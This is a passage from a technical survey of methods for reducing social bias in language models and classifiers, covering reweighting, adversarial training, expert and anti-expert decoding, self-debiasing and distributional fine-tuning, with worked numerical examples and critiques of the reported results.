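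The detector was also not very good at its task. With BERT, it was right 76% of the time on sentiment and 85% on occupations, but always predicting that the main model would succeed would have been right about 76% and 83% of the time. Orgad and Belinkov describe the detector's results as "non-trivial accuracy". They also stress that its confidence was well calibrated, but always predicting a 76% chance of success on sentiment would be well calibrated too.

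BLIND's auxiliary model gave a probability above 0.5 to the right answer for 94% of the tweets that the main model classified correctly, but for only 22% of those the main model got wrong. For biographies, the figures were 95% and 33%. BLIND therefore mostly reduced the weight of examples that the main model already got right, which shifted training towards those it got wrong.

Just Train Twice does this more directly. It trains a model for one or two passes, then runs a second round of training in which each example the model got wrong is repeated four to six times. It narrowed the sentiment gap far more than BLIND did, though Orgad and Belinkov used group labels to choose its settings. It made little difference in occupation prediction.

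Orgad and Belinkov suspect that BLIND did worse than their version with group labels because its success detector missed so many failures. The gender detector, but not the success detector, reduced the weight of 66% of the biographies that the main model got wrong. A stronger success detector might help, but it would also get better at finding examples that are easy for good reasons. Orgad and Belinkov still recommend collecting a small validation set with group labels, since a method that doesn't need such labels can hide the bias that remains.

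### Adversarial training at every layer

*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) also uses success detectors but replaces the reweighting with adversarial training. After one ordinary pass over the data, each layer of the main model's encoder has its own detector. The system marks a training example as biased if the detector's score exceeds a threshold. At first, about 70% of the examples exceed it. The system also marks every example that the main model gets wrong, on the grounds that these contain harder biases.

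A second classifier at each layer then predicts whether an example is marked. The encoder trains on the main task and also receives this classifier's reversed gradient, which should gradually make marked and unmarked examples harder to tell apart in the encoder's representations. Yin and colleagues also choose settings without group labels, and they stop training before accuracy falls below 98% of the best.

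The improvements are much larger than BLIND's. With BERT, the sentiment gap fell from 0.243 to 0.137, while accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.6%. The occupation gap fell from 0.135 to 0.101, and accuracy from 86.9% to 85.7%. In the paper's runs of BLIND, the gaps were 0.202 for sentiment and 0.136 for occupation. A version with a detector at only one layer reached a sentiment gap of 0.145, so most of that gain came without the extra layers. The extra layers mattered more for occupations, where the one-layer version reached only 0.128.

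It is hard to say why the method works. The marked group combines the easiest examples with the misclassified ones, and nothing in the loss refers to gender or dialect. Yin and colleagues call their detectors' accuracy on sentiment notably high because it exceeded 79% with BERT before adversarial training, but always predicting success would have scored about 77%. Their comparison lacks a random-label control, which would show how much of the gain comes from the detectors rather than from adversarial training in general.

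The paper also contains errors that make the comparison less reliable. It calls the second language model DeBERTa when describing the experiments and RoBERTa in the results. It reports the reduction in the occupation gap as both 2.4 and 3.4 points, and the table supports 3.4. In the occupation test with BERT, the sufficiency scores for ordinary training, both projection methods and BLIND match those of Orgad and Belinkov to three decimals, although some of the accuracies differ. Yin and colleagues probably took these scores from the earlier paper instead of measuring them again. MABR's gains are promising, but an independent replication with a random control would be more useful than another comparison of this kind.

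### Names and profiles instead of group labels

Other methods replace group labels with correlated information. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) uses people's names, representing each one as the average of the word vectors for the first and last name. These vectors carry social associations. When the researchers sorted the names in the biographies into 12 clusters, some were mostly female and one consisted mostly of Asian names.

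Their more effective variant adds a penalty to the loss. For each occupation, the penalty measures the covariance, among people who hold that occupation, between the name vector and the probability that the classifier assigns to the occupation. If the classifier systematically gives female surgeons a lower probability of being surgeons than male ones, the penalty is large. This targets something close to the true-positive-rate gap, whereas BLIND targets whatever is easy to predict. The classifier never receives the names as input, so developers need them only during training.

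On a dataset for predicting high incomes, the penalty lowered the gender gap from 0.299 to 0.163 and the race gap from 0.120 to 0.080, while the average true-positive rate over the two classes fell only from 79.5% to 79.0%. This test favoured the method because the dataset contained no names, so Romanov and colleagues generated them from each person's recorded race and gender. On the biographies, which have real names, they also report lower race and gender bias with almost no loss in the overall true-positive rate. They had to infer race from the names, so the race result is partly circular, because the penalty also uses names as a proxy for race.

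Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) report in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* that their method outperformed earlier label-free methods on two tasks with two models. With a small amount of group-labeled data, it also outperformed common debiasing methods.

The most recent method, H-SAL, uses people's descriptions of themselves. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, tested it on answers from four Stack Exchange forums, where a classifier predicts whether users will rate an answer as helpful. A language model turns each answer into a vector x and its author's profile text into a vector h. The method multiplies x by h for every answer and averages the results:

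Ω = (1/n) · Σ x hᵀ

This matrix records which directions in the answer vectors vary together with the profiles. A standard decomposition ranks those directions by strength, and the method removes the strongest 50 from every x. A simple classifier then learns to predict helpfulness from what is left, and the profiles are needed only for training.

Removing what an answer shares with its author's profile does not necessarily remove what it shares with the author's group. Shao and colleagues give a lower bound on the correlation between two variables that are each correlated with a third. If those two correlations are a and b, both non-negative, the bound is ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), or zero if that is negative. The bound is 0.62 when both correlations are 0.9 and zero when both are 0.7, so it is only useful here if the profiles are strongly related to both the answers and the group.

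Averaged over BERT and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the gap between Stack Overflow authors from different countries fell from 11.5 to 2.0 points, while accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%. Removing 50 random directions only reduced the gap to 10.8 points, so the choice of directions mattered. A version that used country labels reduced it to 3.4 points, but it removed far fewer directions, so its weaker result does not show that labels are less informative than profiles.

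The evidence for gender is weak. On the forum Super User, the gender gap fell from 11.6 to 10.4 points with H-SAL and to 10.7 with random directions. The test set there has only 188 entries per gender, roughly half of them helpful, so one answer can shift a group's true-positive rate by about a point. On Stack Overflow, the gap rose from 0.3 to 1.5 points. Before debiasing, the classifiers in these gender tests predicted helpfulness with only 54% to 59% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Shao and colleagues did not test race.

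## Correcting a text generator with expert and anti-expert models

A text generator chooses each word from tens of thousands of candidates, and developers can correct that choice without retraining the generator. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, do this with two small language models, an expert trained on wanted text and an anti-expert trained on unwanted text. At every step, the two small models and the large target model read the text so far and give each candidate word w a probability. The method combines them as

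new probability of w ∝ target(w) · (expert(w) / anti-expert(w))^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. On the log scale, this adds α times the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits to the target's logits. The result is a product of experts in which the anti-expert has a negative exponent. Unlike a bias-only model, both small models keep running for as long as the generator is in use.

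### One word, worked through

Suppose the text so far is "The woman works in the hospital, she is a", and the models give these probabilities for the next word:

| | Nurse | Doctor | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Expert | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Anti-expert | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Expert divided by anti-expert | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Corrected, α = 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
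| Corrected, α = 2 | 8% | 33% | 59% |

At α = 1, the corrected probabilities equal the expert's because the anti-expert happens to match the target model exactly and cancels it. Setting α = 2 squares the ratios and makes "doctor" four times as likely as "nurse", reversing the original stereotype. The formula does not stop the correction at an even balance, so developers have to find a suitable α by measurement.

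The expert alone would be a poor substitute for the target model because it is small and its training text covers few topics. Dividing its probabilities by the anti-expert's removes most of these weaknesses. If both small models learned from internet comments and both give "lol" a probability of 5%, the ratio is 1 and the word's odds depend only on the target model.

When developers have no wanted text, they can use the target model itself as the expert. The formula then becomes target(w)^(1+α) / anti-expert(w)^α. This version works only if the anti-expert is more biased than the target. It would change nothing in the example above, because the anti-expert there is no more stereotyped than the target.

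Liu, Sap and colleagues also limit which words the small models can affect. Before combining the probabilities, they keep only the target model's most probable words, up to a total probability of 90%. This prevents the experts from introducing nonsense, but if the target model gives "surgeon" a very low probability for a woman, the experts cannot restore it.

### Less toxicity, but not smaller gaps

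The original experiments covered toxicity and sentiment. For toxicity, Liu, Sap and colleagues trained the small models on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million harmless comments, then used them to steer GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52.0% to 12.8%, but raised perplexity from 25.5 to 32.4. Generating text from the expert alone gave 46.4%, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two small models. With only an anti-expert, the share was 19.1% but perplexity reached 52.0.

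Training on about 650 comments was enough to match the strongest earlier method in the comparison. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, produced the toxicity scores. Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging the corrected text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic.

A generator can produce less toxic text about everyone and still treat groups differently. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, using 175 pairs of openings that differ only in a gendered word. DExperts, whose experts were trained on toxicity, lowered the share of openings with toxic continuations from 71.4% to 19.7%. But the gender gap in toxicity fell only from 20.6 to 20.0 points. The gap in regard rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.87 points, and the gap in perplexity rose from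 5.5 to 6.3.

In *LIDAO*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested DExperts with the same pairs of openings and the same target model. It narrowed the gender gap in sentiment from 4.4 to 1.4 points but the gap in toxicity only from 9.4 to 8.6. The fluency results also differed between the two papers. Perplexity rose from 24.6 to 30.8 in the first paper and fell from 22.2 to 16.0 in *LIDAO*, so the two teams probably ran DExperts with different settings. Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that the experts lose their effect on text unlike their training data.

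An anti-expert trained on labels that wrongly mark African American English as toxic will learn to associate the dialect with toxicity, and the correction will steer the generator away from writing in the dialect.

### Experts trained on stereotypes

In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula directly to gender, race and religion. Their training text came from RedditBias, a collection of biased sentences from Reddit. They trained the anti-expert on stereotypes and the expert on anti-stereotypes, which pair a group with an attribute usually associated with another group. Each model needed only about 505 sentences for gender or race and 947 to 982 for religion.

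Some of the wanted sentences are odd examples of fairness. One anti-stereotype for gender, "the programming lady is probably cute and really nice", changes the woman's job but still includes a judgment of her looks.

Tong and colleagues corrected GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) with two copies of GPT-2 Small, and Llama 3.2 3B with two copies of Llama 3.2 1B. They ran each setting once. Each table cell gives the score before and after correction. Regard gaps and Hellinger distances are multiplied by 100.

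| | GPT-2 Medium, gender | GPT-2 Medium, race | Llama 3.2 3B, gender | Llama 3.2 3B, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score (50 is unbiased) | 65.6 → 63.1 | 61.4 → 50.1 | 67.3 → 62.4 | 63.9 → 51.4 |
| Gap in regard | 1.97 → 1.47 | 2.05 → 1.84 | 1.56 → 1.07 | 1.57 → 0.84 |
| Hellinger distance | 13.5 → 13.0 | 8.7 → 9.6 | 19.4 → 25.8 | 10.0 → 28.3 |
| Meaningful option preferred | 93.6% → 92.4% | 92.4% → 90.8% | 94.9% → 92.8% | 92.2% → 88.3% |
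| Perplexity | 19.1 → 20.1 | 19.1 → 20.1 | 10.4 → 11.0 | 10.4 → 11.0 |

The stereotype scores for race improved to almost exactly 50 with both targets, while those for gender stayed above 62. The gaps in regard also narrowed, but they were tiny from the start. A value of 1.97 means a difference of 0.0197 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the gender gap in regard rose from 0.56 to 1.20 with GPT-2 Small as the target, so changes of this size may well be noise.

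For religion, GPT-2 Medium's stereotype score fell from 62.6 to 46.9, slightly past the balanced point. Its gap in regard fell from 8.1 to 3.2, the expert pair's largest improvement in regard, but its gap in toxicity grew from 4.4 to 5.9.

The Hellinger distance compares the next-word probabilities after two prompts that mention different groups. Before scaling, it runs from 0 when the probabilities are identical to 1 when the prompts have no possible next word in common. For race, the correction nearly tripled this distance in Llama. Tong and colleagues suggest that the distance reflects the average over all words, while the stereotype score concentrates on the worst ones. When they fine-tuned Llama directly on anti-stereotypes, the distance fell to 8.1, so the training sentences probably did not cause the increase. More likely, the two small models assign different probabilities to many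 ordinary words after the name of a group, and the formula carries these differences over to the target model.

The method looks better than direct fine-tuning on the stereotype score for race (50.1 against 58.2 with GPT-2 Medium) but no better on gender (63.1 against 62.5). Fine-tuning the target model widened the gap in regard in three of the four cases, whereas the expert pair narrowed it in all four. Training took about 5 minutes for the small models and 20 for the target models.

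Using only an anti-expert brought some stereotype scores about as close to 50 as using it with an expert did, but it made the model's predictions much worse. For race, Llama scored 48.2 but ranked a meaningful word above a nonsensical one on only 73.8% of the items. Since random choices also score 50, part of the apparent debiasing may come from worse predictions.

Two choices in the evaluation make the results hard to generalise. Tong and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 5 and chose 1 because it brought the stereotype score closest to 50, which favours the method on that metric. The Hellinger distance was lowest when α was 3. They also measured perplexity only once and listed the same figure for gender, race and religion, although each has its own pair of experts.

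The stereotype score also depends on how closely the training sentences resemble the test. With GPT-2 Small as the target, experts trained on RedditBias lowered the gender score from 62.7 to 58.1. Experts trained on sentences from StereoSet, which is also the source of the score, lowered it to 46.6. Tong and colleagues warn about fitting a correction to a particular dataset. They suggest that developers who know how a model will be used, such as for writing job advertisements, could collect sentences for that purpose.

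### Fewer nurses of either gender

Because the target's original prediction remains available, developers can see how the correction changes the probability of every word. Tong and colleagues tested the prompt "The X works in the hospital, Y is a", filling in "man" and "he" or "woman" and "she". GPT-2 Small, the target in this test, was about ten times as likely to continue with "nurse" for the woman as for the man. An ideal correction would make "nurse" less likely for women and more likely for men, leaving the word about as common overall. The actual correction instead discouraged "nurse" in general.

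Tong and colleagues trace this to the counter-examples. If the anti-expert is trained on "The woman works as a nurse" and the expert on "The woman works as a doctor", the small models differ in which job they were trained on as well as who holds it. Training the expert on "The man works as a nurse" instead might change the correction.

The earlier example can show why this matters. Suppose the target gives a man 10% for "nurse", 40% for "doctor" and 50% for any other word, and that the small models produce the same ratios for him as for the woman. At α = 1:

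| | Nurse | Doctor | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, before | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Woman, after | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Man, before | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Man, after | 3% | 55% | 41% |

The correction leaves the odds of "nurse" over "doctor" 16 times as high for the woman as for the man, as they were before, although a test with prompts only about women would show perfect balance. Any correction that uses the same ratios for both groups leaves this gap unchanged. To narrow it, the training texts for the expert and anti-expert should contain each job equally often and differ only in who holds it.

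The same problem appears in averages over the gender items in StereoSet. On average, the correction moved 0.0003 of probability from the stereotyped word towards its opposite, but it lowered the combined probability of the two words by 0.0036, about eleven times as much. It also lowered the probability of the nonsensical option by 0.001.

Trigger, an older method by Sheng and colleagues, searches for a string of words that makes a model's output less biased when placed before the prompt. It moved four times as much probability away from stereotypes as the expert pair did, but lowered the combined probability of both words five times as much.

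### Using only unwanted text

Writing balanced counter-examples is difficult, particularly with more than two groups. Some methods avoid the task by modelling only what the generator should not write. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) runs the target model twice instead of training a second one. The first run uses the ordinary text. The second adds an opening such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" and serves as the anti-expert.

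Write p(w) for a word's ordinary probability and q(w) for its probability after the added opening. The method leaves a word alone if q(w) is no higher than p(w). Otherwise it multiplies p(w) by

exp(−λ · (q(w) − p(w)))

and finally rescales all the probabilities. If the opening raises "nurse" from 40% to 60% and λ is 10, the factor is 0.14. After rescaling, "nurse" has a probability of 8%, "doctor" 15% and any other word 76%. "Doctor" gains only because "nurse" loses, and the balance among the words without a penalty stays the same.

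The penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities, whereas DExperts uses their ratio. If the opening makes a rare word ten times as likely, raising it from 0.1% to 1%, the penalty multiplies the word's probability by 0.91, which hardly changes it. A common word that rises from 40% to 44% has its probability multiplied by 0.67. A stereotype that depends on many rare words could therefore go largely uncorrected.

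Schick and colleagues considered asking the model for text that isn't racist, but rejected this partly because language models at the time handled negation badly. An opening such as "the following text is not racist" also makes racism a more likely topic, because people rarely write that before text about something unrelated.

The toxicity test used GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The share of continuations with unwanted content, averaged over six kinds including threats and identity attacks, fell from 39.4% without correction to 28.8% at λ = 10 and 17.6% at λ = 100. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 17.6 at λ = 10 and 21.4 at λ = 100. Human raters found toxicity in 39.0% of uncorrected continuations and 19.7% of corrected ones, and judged the corrected text slightly more fluent.

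CrowS-Pairs, a test similar to StereoSet, measures group bias by having a model compare two sentences. A score of 50 counts as unbiased, as it does on StereoSet. On RoBERTa-large, self-debiasing lowered the race score from 64.2 to 52.3 and the gender score from 58.4 to 54.2. On BERT-base, it lowered the race score from 58.1 to 54.5 and the gender score from 58.0 to 51.9.

The score for sexual orientation got worse on all three models Schick and colleagues tested, rising from 67.9 to 77.4 on BERT-base. They point out that both sentences in a pair can be discriminatory, as in "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same claim about straight men. The added opening then makes both more likely, and there is no clear reason why the method would penalise the stereotyped one more.

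Yang and colleagues tested self-debiasing on the text GPT-2 writes about men and women. The gap in regard fell from 3.7 to 2.9, but the Hellinger distance rose from 15.2 to 21.2 and perplexity from 11.4 to 18.6. Tong and colleagues similarly found that the expert pair narrowed Llama's gap in regard but pushed its next-word probabilities further apart.

The method relies on the model's ability to recognize offensive text, which improves with size. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text had one of the six unwanted qualities, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT2-XL was right 72.7% of the time, and T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, was right 87.3% of the time.

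Sun, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation*, return to using a separate model. Their method, EXPOSED, trains a small model on hate speech, offensive tweets, RedditBias and posts about the MeToo movement. They call this model a debiasing expert, but it functions as an anti-expert. As in self-debiasing, the method applies an exponential penalty to words that this model assigns a higher probability than the target model does.

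On BBQ, a set of questions that can elicit stereotyped answers, EXPOSED lowered the bias score of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo from 0.21 to 0.07, where 0 means no bias. DExperts lowered it to 0.15. On Winogender, the correlation between the model's use of female pronouns and the real share of women in each job fell from 0.92 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 for DExperts. Both results were best at λ = 100 and worse at 150, which Sun and colleagues attribute to garbled text at high settings.

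The formula suggests another reason. To catch borderline words, Sun and colleagues also apply the exponential to words that the anti-expert finds up to 5 percentage points less likely than the target does. The exponent is positive for those words, so the factor meant to lower their probability raises it. At λ = 100, the probability of a word that is 4 points less likely under the anti-expert is multiplied by about 55, while that of a word 20 points less likely is unchanged. As printed, the formula also applies softmax to probabilities instead of logits, which would make nearly all words equally likely, so the actual program presumably does something else.

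The toxicity comparison is unreliable. The figures for uncorrected GPT-Neo, including the perplexity of 17.5, are identical to those Schick and colleagues had reported for GPT2-XL. The toxicity figures in the DExperts row match an earlier result for a list of banned words. These rows can't be measurements of GPT-Neo and DExperts, and they also weaken confidence in the BBQ and Winogender comparisons.

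### Scoring whole sentences

Every method so far scores each word using only the words before it, but a word that looks offensive in that context may be harmless once the sentence is complete. In *Mix and Match*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) instead multiply scores for whole sentences. One score measures fluency, another measures the desired quality, and others can measure how close a rewritten sentence stays to the original.

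Multiplying whole-sentence scores brings back Hinton's difficulty, because converting the products into probabilities requires a total over every possible sentence. Mix and Match avoids computing this total by changing one word at a time. It hides a word, uses BERT to propose a replacement, and accepts the new sentence with a probability that depends on how its score compares with the old one's. The total cancels in that comparison. Any existing classifier can supply a score, whatever vocabulary it uses, but the system has to go through each sentence 8 to 15 times.

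Its debiasing task was to make characters in short stories less passive, for example by replacing "dream" with "pursue". The score for this quality counted verbs from a list. The task addresses a real form of bias in how stories portray people, but the score does not measure whether women and men end up with equally active roles.

### Later methods and larger models

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their method, LIDAO, on two models with about 7 billion parameters, OPT and Falcon. They prove that a text's attitude is independent of the group it mentions if each word, given the words before it, is related to only one of the two. The generator may therefore write "she" or something negative, as long as no single word depends on both attitude and group. At each word, LIDAO adjusts a few of the model's parameters to weaken the word's link to either the attitude or the group. It then raises the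 adjusted model's probabilities to the power τ and the original model's to the power 1 − τ, multiplies them together, and restores the parameters.

With OPT, LIDAO lowered the gender gap in regard from 11.6 to 1.1 points, but perplexity rose from 23.6 to 42.1. With Falcon, the gap in sentiment fell from 6.4 to 3.0 and perplexity rose only from 27.4 to 30.9. These gaps depend on the gender named in the generated text. When Liu, Wang and colleagues also counted the gender named in the prompt, the method did considerably worse, and they had to extend it. They did not test for racial bias.

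A product can also work without a model of unwanted text. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, run the same model on the original prompt and on a copy that hides words such as "woman" or "Muslim" behind a neutral marker. They combine the two as

new probability of w ∝ original(w)^(1−λ) · masked(w)^λ

with λ between 0 and 1. If the original prompt gives "nurse" 40%, "doctor" 10% and other words 50%, and the masked one gives 25%, 25% and 50%, then λ = 0.5 yields 32%, 16% and 51%. At λ = 1 the result equals the masked prediction. Unlike the α in DExperts, λ cannot push the balance past that point.

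COFT then removes words that are improbable in either version. Fayyazi and colleagues report that, across six models, it lowered standard bias measures by 30% to 55%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on reasoning tasks and less than 11% extra computation. They also give a statistical guarantee that the remaining candidates include the true next word with a chosen probability. This guarantee applies to text like the sample used to set the threshold, and if that text contains stereotypes, the true next word may express one.

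COFT masks words only in the prompt, which is a problem for gender because both the masked and unmasked versions receive every word the model generates. Once the model writes "she", the masked version also contains "she", and the two predictions can drift back towards the same stereotype. Proxies in the prompt are also a problem because, as Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge, the method can only act on words that a person or an automatic detector has marked as sensitive.

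Another recent approach uses a reward model to score candidate words, then picks or revises them based on the scores. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, tested three versions on GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using 200 prompts in English and Urdu. Repeated criticism and revision worked best, raising the average bias score by up to 0.40 (higher is better) while preserving fluency. For longer text, Raheem saves time by checking only words that might be biased, but this still roughly doubles the computation for the better models. GPT-4o-mini and 7-billion-parameter models are small by 2026 standards, so there is little evidence on how these corrections behave in the strongest generators.

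### Practical limits

DExperts requires models that share a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the target has a single token for "babysitter" and the expert splits it into "baby" and "sitter", the formula has no pair of probabilities to combine. For this reason, Liu, Wang and colleagues could not apply the published DExperts models to OPT or Falcon. Developers therefore usually need a smaller model from the same family as the target. Self-debiasing and COFT avoid the problem by using the target model for every prediction.

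The extra models also take time and memory. In Liu, Sap and colleagues' test, a 20-token continuation took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 Large alone, 0.19 with two small experts and 0.33 with two large ones. The small experts together have a third as many parameters as the target, yet they doubled the time. Yang and colleagues measured 11.5 gigabytes of memory use for DExperts and 4.5 for the target alone. Self-debiasing needs another run of the target for each kind of bias it should avoid, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large and there are many kinds of bias.

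The formula also can't be used with a service that returns only finished text, because it needs the generator's token probabilities. OpenAI's service for GPT-3 returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so Liu, Sap and colleagues could correct only those. Correcting those still lowered the share of openings with toxic continuations from 51.5% to 11.1% for Ada, a version of GPT-3.

The target model stays as biased as before. If a user runs it without the experts, or a company turns it into a classifier, its output will show the original bias in full. Anyone who controls the system can also reverse the sign of α, which steers the output toward the kind of text the anti-expert produces. Liu, Sap and colleagues did this to produce negative sentiment, and they warn that somebody could generate hateful text the same way.

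## Training a text generator so that it does not learn the bias

Training a generator against a bias-only model is meant to reduce bias in the generator itself, which correcting its output does not do. A generator is in effect a classifier that chooses the next word from tens of thousands of candidates, so in principle the same training method applies at every word.

### A product at every word

The main model reads the whole text so far, and the bias-only model reads only the biased part of it. For each candidate word w:

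combined probability of w ∝ p(w | text so far) · b(w | biased part)

The loss on a document is the sum of −log(combined probability) over the words that actually come next.

Leaving out the overall share of each class causes much larger errors with words than with occupations. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all words and "babysitter" 0.0005%. A bias-only model that uses only a person's gender gives the two words roughly these probabilities everywhere. The main model, used alone, would then overestimate the probability of "babysitter" relative to "the" by a factor of 10,000, so developers would have to divide b by each word's overall share.

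### What would the bias-only model read?

For biographies, the bias-only model can use a recorded gender label as input. Ordinary text has no such label, and one sentence can mention several people, so the model would also have to identify which person the next word describes.

Even a perfect label would cause errors, because a generator needs information about gender to write correctly. Suppose sentences that begin "Maria said that" continue with "she" 20% of the time and "he" 2% of the time. A bias-only model given a label showing that a woman was just mentioned also makes "she" ten times as likely as "he". Dividing by its prediction makes the two words equally likely, so the main model would call Maria "he" as often as "she". Developers could exempt pronouns, but then they would have to decide whether to exempt "pregnant", "actress", "nurse" and every other word that is more common after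 a mention of a woman.

A small language model trained on prejudiced text could serve as the bias model, but it would also learn grammar, topic and style. If it already predicts "of" after "because", the main model gains little by learning that too, so the main model's grammar suffers when the small model is removed after training. Sanh and colleagues saw a similar failure in their main model when their weak model had learned too much of the real task.

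A second small model, the expert, could be trained on unprejudiced text of the same kind to cancel the grammar and style. The bias-only factor would then be the anti-expert's probability divided by the expert's. If the product of this factor and the main model matches the training text, the main model must equal an ordinary generator multiplied by the expert's probability and divided by the anti-expert's. This is the *DExperts* formula built into a single model, and it would have the same faults, such as making "nurse" less likely for everyone.

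A limited literature search found no study that trained a generator this way and tested it on race or gender. The closest match in form is *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021), which fine-tunes a text generator in a product with a frozen bias-only model. The generator estimates how probable the rest of the input is under each possible label, and the bias-only model estimates the probability of each label. After training, the system replaces the bias-only model's estimates with equal probabilities for all labels. But the system classifies sentence pairs, and it was tested on dataset shortcuts rather than social bias.

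Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to a text generator. They trained a small set of extra parameters, called security vectors, on 100 harmful questions and answers. They then froze these parameters, kept them on while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, and turned them off afterwards. With the vectors on, the model already gives harmful answers, so harmful training examples cause little loss and barely change its own parameters.

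Zhou, Lu and colleagues report that the vectors kept the model from learning harmful behaviour from 1,000 further examples, and that the model still learned a new task about as well as with direct fine-tuning. The vectors change the model's internal computation instead of multiplying its output probabilities, so the method is not strictly a product of experts. One of the test sets covers hateful speech, but the study did not test for race or gender bias.

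Bordia and Bowman (2019) addressed gender bias more directly, without a product of experts. In *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, they trained a recurrent network with a loss penalty that shrinks the gender component of its word embeddings. On three text collections, the penalty reduced gender bias up to a certain strength, beyond which perplexity rose and the model became unstable.

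### Setting the share of texts about women

The nearest method that researchers have tested on gender multiplies probabilities of whole texts. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, started with GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it then wrote were about women. They wanted 50%, and defined the target as

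new probability of text x ∝ a(x) · exp(λ · φ(x))

Here a(x) is the original model's probability for the text, and φ(x) is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The exponential therefore multiplies the probability of every woman's biography by the same number. To reach 50%, that number has to be 0.926 / 0.074, or about 12.5, which makes λ about 2.53. By an older theorem that Khalifa and colleagues use, the resulting model has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any model that gives the desired share. KL divergence is the average difference between two models' log-probabilities for texts drawn from one of them.

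Dividing by a crude bias-only model that reflects only how common each gender is would have the same effect. This model would assign 0.074 to texts about women and 0.926 to the rest, so dividing by these numbers would favour texts about women by the same factor of 12.5.

With several targets, such as shares for women, scientists and athletes, each feature has its own λ and simple division no longer works. Khalifa and colleagues draw 20,000 texts from the original model, weight each one by its exponential factor, and calculate the weighted shares. They then adjust the λs by gradient descent until the shares are close to the targets. When the only target is the share of women, a λ of 1 gives about 18%, 2 gives 37%, and 2.53 gives 50%.

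### Training a model to match the product

The formula can compare two finished texts, but it cannot write one, because it doesn't say which word should come next. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a new model to imitate it:

1. Copy the original model. The copy will become the new model.
2. Draw texts from a sampling model, which at first is the original.
3. Weight each text by a(x) · exp(λ · φ(x)), divided by the probability that the sampling model gave it.
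4. Update the new model to make each text more probable, in proportion to its weight.
5. When the new model comes closer to the target than the sampling model is, use it for sampling from then on, and repeat.

In the first round, a woman's biography has a weight of 12.5 and any other biography has a weight of 1. In a sample of 1,000 biographies, the 74 about women and the 926 others then have nearly equal total weights. Reweighting gives the same balance, but here the model generates the examples. As the sampling model generates more biographies of women, the weights become more even and the training more efficient. At the end, the developers keep only the new model, which needs no extra computation to generate text.

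The method changed the shares substantially, but none reached 50%. In four of the tests, Khalifa and colleagues also required every biography to be about one field.

| Required field | Women, before | Women, after (target 50%) | Field, before | Field, after (target 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 36.7% | – | – |
| Sports | 7.4% | 31.9% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Art | 7.4% | 36.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
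| Business and politics | 7.4% | 37.7% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Science | 7.4% | 28.8% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

The 7.4% figure is the share among all biographies, so the table doesn't show how many of the original model's scientists or athletes were women. A further test had four targets at once, 40% each for science and art and 10% each for sports and business. Science rose from 1.5% to 20.1% and art from 10.9% to 31.6%, while sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business from 10.9% to 10.2%.

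Khalifa and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the difficulty of training a model to match the product. Their stopping rule may also contribute, because they stop adjusting λ when the squared distance from the targets falls below 0.01. With a single target of 50%, that allows a share of 40%.

The measurement is rough too. A simple rule classifies a text as being about a woman based on the percentage of its pronouns that are female, but one of the published samples introduces an "american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and then calls her "he". The evaluation texts are also only 40 tokens long, and a text that ends before its first pronoun presumably doesn't count as female. If a fifth of the texts had no pronoun, a model that met the target exactly would write 50% about women, 30% about men and 20% about people of unstated gender.

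*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) keeps the target but changes how training measures the distance to it. The original measure mainly penalizes the new model for giving too little probability to texts that are likely under the target. The paper tests three alternatives, and all of them balanced gender in biographies of scientists better than the original did. The best one mainly penalizes the model for producing texts that are unlikely under the target, and it seemed to make the output less varied.

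They also applied the method to religion. GPT-2's text about Muslims had an average regard score of 0.385, compared with 0.568 for text about Christians. They used the Christian score as the target. Averaged over the training variants, the score for Muslims rose from 67.7% to 80.1% of the Christian score, closing a little over a third of the gap.

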